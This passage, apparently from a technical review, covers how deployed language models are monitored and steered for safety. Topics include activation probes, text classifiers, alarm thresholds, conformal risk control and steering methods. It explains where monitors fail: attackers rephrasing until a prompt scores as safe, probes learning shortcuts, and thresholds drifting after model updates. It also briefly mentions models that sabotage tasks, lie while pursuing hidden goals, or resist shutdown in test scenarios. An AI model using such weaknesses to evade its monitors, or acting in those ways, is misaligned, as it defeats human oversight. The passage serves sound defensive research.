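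The probe and the text classifiers also made partly independent errors. The probe's ranking of the attack exchanges by suspiciousness matched the larger text classifier's ranking less closely than the smaller text classifier's did. Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two text classifiers did together. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mix on the test data itself, which slightly inflates the result, but an equal mix did nearly as well. Anthropic's two-stage production system is built on this combination.

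The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The threshold wouldn't have prevented this, because it was set using WildChat, which is mostly everyday conversation. A chemistry teacher could see a false alarm rate much higher than 0.1%.

### Very long prompts

Cunningham and colleagues cut off their test exchanges at 20,000 tokens. Some commercial models accept prompts of about a million tokens, and a probe trained on short text can fail badly at that length. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes use the hidden states at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

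Most of the probes were trained on 3,175 short examples and then tested on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code with a request inserted in it. Other tests used conversations about security, some harmless throughout and some that became malicious over several turns.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
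|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

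Averaging scores over the whole prompt fails because of dilution. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even very high scores on those tokens barely move the average. Taking the highest running average avoids dilution, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. The probe that used this method flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations. A streaming monitor that raises an alarm at the first high score faces the same risk in a long conversation.

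An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily in the average. This helps with short prompts, but in a very long prompt the many irrelevant tokens still outweigh the few that matter. Training on long prompts fixes this but multiplies the training cost by 22, mainly because the hidden states no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

The rolling attention probe gets most of the benefit when trained only on short examples. It computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result. This way, a request can stand out in a prompt of any length, and a single stray token has less influence. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the better versions, found a similarly accurate probe after about 2,500 attempts.

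No method in the table does well in every column. The rolling attention probe misses about a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns, and the probe that catches the most of these attacks flags too many harmless conversations to be usable. The percentages for harmless conversations are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, so small differences in that column mean little.

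Google has used these findings in the probes it runs on Gemini. However, Kramár and colleagues studied only users' prompts and did not test whether their probes could flag an answer partway through.

### Forecasting harm from hidden states

*AERIC* (2026) applies probes to half-written answers, in particular to harm that is implicit, such as dangerous advice in a kind and reasonable tone. Like the text guard StreamGuard, it tries to raise the alarm before the harm appears. Its score at each token combines three linear probes:

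g_t = f_t − αc_t + βr_t

The hazard score, f_t, estimates whether harmful text will begin within a set number of tokens. The support score, c_t, measures evidence that the answer is safe or calming, and the formula subtracts it so that an emotional but helpful answer doesn't raise an alarm. The residual score, r_t, compares the current hidden state with a summary of the prompt's hidden states. It is trained on pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same prompt. The constants α and β weight the support and residual scores, and a running average smooths the total.

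The monitor first compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers with a fixed formula that takes up a few megabytes. Each of the monitor's three parts has 128 weights and one bias, so training adjusts only 387 numbers.

The paper compares monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which the danger depends on context, AERIC scored 0.714 using hidden states from Qwen3-8B, and Stream Qwen3Guard scored 0.683. On a set of harmful advice, AERIC scored 0.858 and Stream Qwen3Guard scored 0.822. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so AERIC's lead is plausible but uncertain.

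Most of AERIC's gain comes from recognising that an answer is safe rather than from predicting that harm is near. With only the hazard score, which predicts harm, AERIC scored 0.687 on harmful advice, well below Stream Qwen3Guard. Adding the support score, which recognises safe answers, raised this to 0.843, and the residual score added the rest of the gain.

The early-warning results look more impressive, but they don't show whether the alarms were correct. On direct harmful requests from HarmBench, AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens in 64.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 10.6% for Stream Qwen3Guard. The test counted every alarm, whether or not the answer was harmful. Qwen3-8B may well have refused many of the requests, and a guard should not raise an alarm during a refusal. AERIC raised an alarm within the first eight tokens in 57.5% of the answers, so it was probably responding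 largely to the request. Its threshold also allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe answers in the calibration data, while the text guards used their standard settings.

AERIC has a clearer advantage in speed. On 63 harmful prompts, it added 2.3% to the time needed to generate an answer of up to 64 tokens, compared with 79.4% for Stream Qwen3Guard.

### Unfamiliar data and updated models

Probes often classify examples like their training data almost perfectly but fail on others. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models, each with one set of harmful requests and one set of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same sets, but they detected only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

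To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced only the dangerous part of harmful requests, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for instance. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, but most of the false alarms disappeared when the researchers rephrased them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

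These failures come at least partly from the training data. If most of the harmful examples are short how-to questions and most of the harmless ones are not, a probe can learn to tell them apart by phrasing without learning anything else.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found a similar shortcut in probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. A classifier that used only the length of the texts and their position in the conversation, with no hidden states, could pass the standard tests with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

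Their remedy resembles the matched pairs used to repair HaloGuard. They added to the training data the same conversations without the injection, along with harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six open models, false alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection, and fell from 92–98% to 3–16% on the harmless look-alikes. With a threshold set using normal traffic, the probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications that the training data did not cover, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and the threshold.

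Adding more training data of the same kind may improve a probe only slightly. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers almost always train probes on synthetic text. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths for probes that detect harmful replies or high-stakes situations, but by as much as 0.21 for probes that judge whether a model followed its instructions.

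A probe can also fail because the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two small open models, then tested them without retraining after common updates to the models. Only 1% to 3% of the probes lost 0.05 or more in AUROC after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, compared with 43% to 54% after fine-tuning, which trains the model further. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless look-alikes degraded least. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still in the activations, but in a different direction.

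A monitor's false-positive rate can change sharply even when its AUROC barely moves. AUROC depends only on how cases rank against each other, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, while the number of scores above a fixed threshold can jump. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) observed this problem with published updates to open models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. A text guard avoids this particular problem because its own network stays the same when the protected model changes.

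### What a probe score shows

A high score means that the hidden states resemble those labeled "harmful" in training. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model intends harm or that the hidden states contain information missing from the text.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows mathematically that a fixed model's hidden states contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the full text, because the model computes them from that text. With unlimited computing power and a copy of the model, a text monitor could therefore do at least as well as any probe, provided it receives everything the model received, including any instructions hidden from the user. Real text monitors have limited computing power, so a probe can still do better by making useful information easier to extract.

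*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the original hidden states matter in practice. In one task, the researchers asked models moral questions with and without a hint from the user, and trained monitors to predict whether the hint had changed the answer. They then ran the same exchanges through the model again with the question paraphrased, with the whole exchange pasted into a single message, or with a note added saying that the conversation was a replay.

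Monitors trained on the altered runs predicted the original behaviour nearly as well. Across this task and a similar one on prompt injection, using the original hidden states improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered version. The advantage was larger where paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour, which is where the exact computation should matter most. These monitors were extra weights spread through the model, so a linear probe might gain more or less from the original hidden states.

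A probe can also identify content correctly without revealing anything about its purpose. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a linear probe on a small model's hidden states while the model wrote insecure code. The probe scored such code just as confidently when the model presented it as an example of what not to do. A monitor meant to keep insecure code out of a product might reasonably flag both cases, but someone investigating whether a model was trying to sabotage the product would need other evidence. This limitation also matters for researchers who use a probe's weights as a steering direction, because a direction that predicts harmful text does not necessarily cause it.

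The strongest evidence that probes can detect something closer to intent comes from work on deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a broad collection of knowing falsehoods, which can include statements that happen to be true. The probes detected sabotage in long transcripts of agents at work. They also detected lies by models with a hidden goal, where an earlier study had found probes ineffective. A shortcut based on phrasing or length would be less likely to work in such different settings, although the researchers still had to decide which statements counted as knowing falsehoods.

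## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Text guards and probes both produce scores, so moving the alarm threshold changes a monitor's recall and false-positive rate without retraining. The best threshold depends on what an alarm triggers and how rare harm is in the traffic.

### What the alarm triggers

Suppose the score is an accurate probability p that an answer is harmful. Acting on an alarm prevents harm of size H if the answer is harmful and does damage of size C if it is harmless. Acting is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

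p > C / (C + H)

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 100. If a mild correction slightly spoils a harmless answer, C might be 1, and the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If a block leaves a user with no answer, C might be 25, and the threshold is 25/125, or 20%. A second check takes some computing time but leaves harmless answers alone, so its threshold can be lower still. If the mild correction works only half the time, H falls to 50 and the threshold for using it rises to about 2%.

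In one of Anthropic's cascades, Cunningham and colleagues made the first classifier sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. At that setting, it sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. Because the second classifier's alarms lead to refusals, they set its threshold to flag only 0.1% of WildChat.

Kramár and colleagues at Google chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of two error rates, with the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts counting ten times as much as the share of attacks missed. A single missed attack still counts for more than a single false alarm, because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. They chose the threshold using data that contained no harmless questions about cybersecurity, so false alarms on those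 questions did not affect it.

Few scores are accurate probabilities. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint, and the model that ranked cases best also produced the least accurate probabilities. Developers therefore usually choose a threshold by measuring error rates on examples.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The monitor raises 900 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. The table shows how changing the monitor affects these results.

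| Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 600 | 1,000 | 38% |

Perfect recall would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would raise it to almost half. Whether a share of 8% is acceptable depends on what the service does after an alarm. If it blocks the answer every time, it frustrates almost 10,000 people to stop 900 harmful exchanges. If it only runs a second check, it rechecks about 0.11% of its traffic and can clear most of the false alarms.

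AUROC is a poor guide to how a monitor performs at such low false-positive rates. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four open models and twelve families of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). When thresholds were set for 1% false positives, the detector with the highest average AUROC (0.962) caught only 17.4% of attacks on average, and no detector caught more than 41.6%.

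Small changes in the threshold can also have large effects on the detection rate. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attacks had very similar scores, so a slightly lower threshold caught all of them.

### Many checks on one answer

A streaming monitor may check an answer hundreds of times, and a single alarm is enough to interrupt it. If each check has a probability p of a false alarm and the n checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

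1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor's false alarm rate per check, p, is 0.01% and it checks each answer 500 times, it would interrupt about 4.9% of harmless answers, or roughly one in 20.

Real checks are correlated, because each one reads almost the same text as the one before. Gao points out that unless we know how strongly they are correlated, we know only that the rate for the whole answer lies between p and np. Here that range is 0.01% to 5%.

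If a monitor runs 500 checks on each of 10,000 harmless answers, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the 5 million checks produce 500 false alarms on average. Those alarms affect about 488 answers (4.9%) if the checks are independent, but only ten (0.1%) if the alarms come in runs of 50 within a single answer.

Correlation between errors reduces the number of interrupted answers, but it concentrates the errors on certain users. A toxicology student might trigger an alarm in every conversation, while most people never see one. Correlation also prevents a developer from calculating the false-alarm rate per answer from the rate per check, so the developer has to run the monitor over complete answers and record the worst score in each. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that handle industrial maintenance, missed its false-alarm target when calibrated on separate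 windows of time but met it when calibrated on whole sequences.

Those complete answers should be about as long as the ones in real use. In Kramár and colleagues' tests of very long prompts, one probe flagged 1.1% of ordinary coding prompts but 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

### One threshold with a limit on false alarms

The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues propose deals with repeated checks by counting errors per answer. As before, s_t is the safety score at step t, and a score below the threshold λ raises an alarm. The quantity that the monitor controls is

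R(λ) = P(s_t < λ at some step t, given that the whole answer is safe)

To find the threshold, the developer collects n safe answers similar to those the monitor will see and scores every step. For any possible λ, the developer can then count the share of these answers that would cause a false alarm, R̂(λ). The method, called conformal risk control, picks the largest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

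Here ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. Adding 1/(n + 1) amounts to counting the next answer as a false alarm, which leaves a margin for the small sample.

With 99 safe answers and a 5% limit, the rule allows at most four false alarms in the calibration data, since (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. The developer takes the lowest score in each answer, sorts the 99 scores and sets λ to the fifth lowest.

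If the next safe answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its lowest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. The answer causes a false alarm only if that score is one of the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%. This proof holds however strongly the checks within an answer are correlated, but it requires the answers to be exchangeable, meaning that the new answer could just as well have been one of the calibration answers. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version that covers other kinds of error.

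A strict limit needs a lot of data. The formula has a solution only if there are at least 19 safe answers for a 5% limit, or at least 999 for a 0.1% limit.

The guarantee also does not cover how much harm the monitor catches, so a monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it. A developer can instead limit the share of harmful answers missed, by calibrating on harmful answers and choosing the smallest λ that meets the limit. The false-alarm rate then depends on the quality of the scores.

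### What the limit means on average

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one set, and it may give a threshold that is too sensitive. With a calibration set of 99 safe answers, the actual rate exceeds 5% about 44% of the time, although it is usually between 3% and 7%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues measured how much results vary between random splits of the data, using software that outlines polyps in medical images. They set a 10% limit on the share of each polyp that the software missed, and repeated the test with 1,000 splits. The share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual runs exceeded the limit.

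Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version, in which the developer chooses how confident to be that the specific threshold in use meets the limit. Gao calculates that 95% confidence in a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent safe cases, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. By the same formula, a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. With 99 cases and a 5% limit, Gao's rule allows one false alarm in the calibration data instead of four. The alarm is therefore harder to trigger, and the monitor catches less harm.

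Neither version protects every group of users, because the limit applies to traffic as a whole. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the same Anthropic classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26.05% of those in a harder one.

### Comparison with a sequential test

The main alternative uses the whole history of scores. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, calculate after each step how much likelier the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

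M_t = P(scores up to step t, given failure) / P(scores up to step t, given success)

The test raises an alarm when the ratio M_t reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm limit. With a 5% limit, the scores have to be 20 times as likely under failure as under success. In a successful run, M_t has an expected value of 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many steps there are.

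The limit is guaranteed only if the two probabilities are known exactly. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them with a small classifier for each step, and estimation errors can break the limit. They therefore recommend a second version, which sets the threshold from the highest ratio in each successful calibration run. This is almost the same as the stricter version of conformal risk control, applied to the ratio instead of the raw score.

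Schirmer and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets:

- MATH contains mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and the small open model Mistral-7B solved 26%, while another model scored each step.
- Anthropic's Red Teaming data contains conversations in which people tried to obtain harmful answers. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored each turn.
- FineHarm contains single exchanges, which a classifier trained on the same dataset scored token by token.

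The single threshold kept false alarms within the limit on all three. The first version of e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results for a 20% limit:

| Data | Failures caught, single threshold | Failures caught, e-valuator | Share of answer or conversation before alarm, single threshold | Share before alarm, e-valuator |
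|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold matches the more complex test on three rows but misses far more harmful conversations on the fourth. Its alarms on that row come earlier partly because the measure counts only the failures each method caught, which makes a method that catches only the obvious cases look fast.

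Sadhuka and colleagues found a clearer advantage to using the history of scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, e-valuator detected 78% of failing runs with a 40% limit, compared with 36% for a calibrated threshold on the raw scores. On MATH with a 30% limit, it stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

The two papers used different models to score the steps, which may explain much of the disagreement. The history probably helps most when individual scores are unreliable, as Llama Guard's seem to have been on the Red Teaming conversations. Better scores can matter more than the choice of method. At a 30% limit, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50% when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation.

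These limits are also far above the 0.1% that Anthropic uses for refusals, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at the rates a large service needs.

### When users or traffic change

Conformal risk control assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set. Attackers deliberately violate this assumption by trying different wordings until one gets a safe score, so a limit on missed harm calibrated on last month's attacks may not hold for this month's. Attackers have less effect on the false-alarm limit because it concerns only safe answers, but it fails when harmless traffic changes. This can happen when a new group of customers arrives or when ordinary users rephrase their questions after a refusal.

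Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect of calibrating on text that differs from real users' prompts. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector's false-positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. Calibrating on an equally small sample of real prompts gave a lower rate, so the small sample did not explain the increase.

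Thresholds can fail to transfer even between collections of real chats. Karne set several monitors to flag 1% of WildChat, and they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat, another public collection. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, thresholds caused no false alarms on 192 calibration replies. After the requests and document formats changed, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another.

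Chance in the calibration sample could explain some of these gaps, but Gao ruled that out in one case. A threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% gave a rate of 18.7% on test tasks for an AI agent. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same source, the probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

### Recalibrating

Operators usually recalibrate the threshold on recent traffic and after any change to the model that produces the scores. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, the threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied more than threefold across six models. Anthropic retuned Claude Fable 5's biology classifier after release.

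Restoring the false-alarm rate takes fairly little work, because almost all traffic is harmless and a developer can treat a random sample as if all of it were. In the example with 10 million exchanges, the developer would estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.109% when the actual rate is 0.1%. If the actual rate were 0.01%, the estimate would be 0.019%, almost twice as high, and someone would have to remove the harmful cases from the sample before estimating the rate.

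Recalibrating can also reveal how weak a monitor is. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset their thresholds using real prompts, the same detector's false-positive rate returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% rate had depended on a threshold that flagged almost a quarter of harmless prompts.

Software can adjust the threshold continuously, but this creates a new risk. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule for scores where higher is worse:

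q_(t+1) = q_t + η(e_t − α)

Here q_t is the threshold, e_t is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. Each alarm raises the threshold, and each step without an alarm lowers it slightly. As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, this keeps the long-run alarm rate at α, whether or not the monitor detects any real problems.

Suppose η is 0.05 and every score rises permanently by 0.5 because the traffic has become more dangerous. Atarmla proves that the monitor will raise about 0.5/0.05 = 10 extra alarms before its alarm rate returns to normal. A slow change is even harder to notice. If scores rise by 0.00001 per case, the alarm rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points, even though scores will be one point higher after 100,000 cases.

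Other methods can keep a valid limit on errors even when an adversary changes the traffic. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes one, but the method needs the true outcome of each answer it lets through. A safety layer rarely gets that information unless someone reviews answers that raised no alarm.

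## Correcting the model's hidden states during generation

Steering changes the model's hidden states directly and leaves its weights unchanged, so an operator can turn it on for a few tokens and then off again. Like a probe, it can be used only by someone who runs the model.

### Adding or removing a fixed direction

The simplest method, activation addition, adds the same list of numbers to every hidden state at a chosen layer:

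h′ = h + αr

Here h is the hidden state, r is the steering direction and α is the strength. To find r, developers usually collect hidden states from two contrasting sets of text and subtract one set's average from the other's. For safety, r can be the average hidden state over safe answers minus the average over harmful ones.

Directional ablation removes the part of the hidden state that lies along r:

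h′ = h − (rᵀh / rᵀr) r

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, safe answers average (1, 2) and harmful ones average (3, 2). The direction r is then (−2, 0). Starting from (4, 1), addition with a strength of 0.5 gives (3, 1), and ablation gives (0, 1). If the state starts at (−1, 1), which is already on the safe side, addition pushes it further that way, to (−2, 1). Ablation moves it back towards the harmful side, to (0, 1), because it removes the component along r whatever its sign.

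Both methods treat every answer alike, which makes harmless answers worse. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a refusal direction to a small Qwen model. The model then refused to write a story romanticising suicide, but it also refused to name two countries that use the euro.

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested activation addition and ablation on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Activation addition barely lowered the attack success rate, from 19.5% to 19.0%. Ablation lowered it to 13.6%, but over-refusal rose from 28% to 43% and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74% to 50%.

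### Steering only when a detector fires

Lee and colleagues' remedy is conditional activation steering, or CAST. It uses a behaviour vector v, which produces refusals, and a condition vector c, which represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests. The update is

h′ = h + g(h) · αv

The gate g(h) is 1 if the hidden state h passes a test and 0 otherwise. The test takes the cosine of the angle between h and its projection onto c, the part of h that lies along c, and compares it with a threshold. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the cosine is 0.6. A search over the training data picks the layer, the threshold, and whether g(h) is 1 above or below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, g(h) was 1 when the cosine at layer 7 was below 0.048.

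On Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. On a Qwen 1.5 model, the rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% for harmless ones. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. If they reverse the comparison, the model refuses everything except one subject, which could suit a health assistant. Restricting the model to one subject worked less well when that subject resembled others, as legal opinions do.

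The gate can fail badly on unfamiliar prompts. In tests for *AlphaSteer* (2025), every model steered with CAST scored 0% on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems. With Llama 3.1 8B, most of the mathematics prompts fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them. Probes trained on narrow data misclassify unfamiliar prompts in the same way.

CAST also does little to monitor the answer. Lee and colleagues describe a gate that can respond to generated text, but according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), their software checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) notes that once the gate opens, the steering stays on for the whole answer. Used this way, CAST is close to a prompt filter, and neither can detect when an answer turns harmful halfway through.

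*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* replaces the on-off gate with a probe's output, which can take any value from 0 to 1, so a hidden state that looks slightly toxic receives weaker steering than one that looks clearly toxic. In the paper's tests on toxic language, CAST's gate often failed to open, so raising the steering strength made little difference.

A gate can also test the result of a correction before accepting it. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, gave a very small model written scenarios in which it chose between accepting a shutdown and keeping a process running. If a detector identifies a shutdown scenario and the model chooses to keep the process running, the software tries up to five correction strengths, starting with the weakest. It accepts the first one that changes the choice, as long as the model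 still puts most of its probability on the two valid answers. If none meets both conditions, the software keeps the original answer.

This caution prevented damage, but it also prevented most of the benefit. The detector raised eight false alarms on the 192 held-out scenarios, and none changed a decision. The policy changed the model's choice in only two scenarios, and in each it worked with the options in one order but not the other.

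### Changing only some of the numbers

Even with a good gate, CAST adds the whole vector v to the hidden state. Many of the numbers in that state, called dimensions, may be unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, and others may already have acceptable values. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two gates for each dimension.

The separability gate is fixed in advance. It uses AUROC to measure how well each dimension's value alone distinguishes unwanted text from wanted text. With 700 examples of each kind, it keeps only dimensions whose AUROC is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

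The posterior gate runs at every token. It models the values of each dimension as two bell curves, one for unwanted text and one for wanted text, and steers the dimension only if its current value is likelier under the unwanted curve. Suppose the unwanted curve is centred on 2, the wanted one on 0, and both are equally wide. The gate would then steer a value of 1.5 and leave a value of 0.4 alone. The full update is

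h′ = h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post ⊙ v)

where m_sep and m_post are lists of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies lists number by number. The gate g(h) still comes from CAST or from a probe.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared methods, each at the strength that gave the least toxicity within two limits on lost ability. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, could fall by at most 3%. With Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with a probe-scaled push, and 0.48% with the new gates added. The gain was smaller on Qwen-3 1.7B, where the gates lowered the rate from 4.06% to 2.32%.

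The posterior gate accounted for most of the effect, beating the separability gate in seven of eight comparisons. Knowing that a dimension currently has an unwanted value is evidently more useful than knowing that it sometimes does. But the tests covered only these two models, and the tasks were avoiding toxic language and avoiding topics such as babies or football. Neither task involves dangerous instructions or a determined attacker.

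### The smallest correction that reaches a boundary

The methods so far push along a direction chosen in advance. A correction can instead be just large enough to bring the hidden state back to a boundary between safe and unsafe states. For a straight boundary this takes one line of arithmetic. Take a hidden state with two numbers, x and y, and let

b(h) = 3x + 4y − 5

The state is safe when b is at least 0. At (0, 0), b is −5. The gradient of b, written ∇b, lists how fast b rises with each number, and here it is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so a step of length 1 in that direction raises b by 5. The nearest safe point to (0, 0) is therefore (0.6, 0.8), a shift of length 1. In general, an unsafe state needs a shift of

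−b(h) ∇b / |∇b|²

The state (1, 0), where b is −2, needs a shift of only 0.4, and the state (3, 1), where b is 8, needs none. Activation addition would move all three states by the same amount.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, apply this kind of correction to fairly large models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their direction v runs from the average hidden state of a model playing other characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to that of the model as its usual helpful assistant. They found that models drift away from the assistant end in some long conversations, for instance with distressed users, and that harmful answers become likelier there. Their correction, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the component along v:

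h′ = h − v · min(vᵀh − τ, 0)

The formula leaves the component unchanged if it is already at least τ and otherwise raises it to exactly τ. When v has length 1, this is the smallest correction for the boundary b(h) = vᵀh − τ.

Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a character, without lowering scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It had to act on several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea without capping, but identified the messages as signs of serious distress when capped.

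The 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on the same tests. They also set τ close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so capping probably adjusts many answers that were fine. None of the four tests measures over-refusal.

### BarrierSteer's curved boundary

A straight boundary may not separate safe from harmful hidden states well, so BarrierSteer, a method from Tran and colleagues, learns a curved one. They ran each of four open models on 320 harmful tasks from HarmBench, using nine kinds of attack, and had a classifier label the answers. Each token's hidden state takes the label of the whole answer, which gives about 2.75 million labelled states per model. The harmless opening words of a harmful answer are therefore labelled unsafe. Anthropic's researchers reduced this problem in their probe with a weighted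 loss.

Four small neural networks then each convert a hidden state h into a number, b_k(h). Training pushes all four numbers to 0 or above for safe states and at least one below 0 for unsafe states.

While the model writes, the software computes these numbers at each token and leaves the state alone if none is negative. Otherwise it applies a rule that engineers use to keep machines within safe limits, the control-barrier condition. With a single boundary b, it is

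∇b(h_t)ᵀu + αb(h_t) ≥ 0

Here h_t is the hidden state at token t, and u is the change from the previous token's state. The first term estimates how much the change raises b. If b is −5 and the strength α is 0.1, the change must raise b by at least 0.5.

Many changes would satisfy the condition. The software picks the one closest to the change that the model made by itself, u₀ = h_t − h_(t−1). When u₀ breaks the condition, the answer is

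u* = u₀ − [(∇bᵀu₀ + αb) / |∇b|²] ∇b

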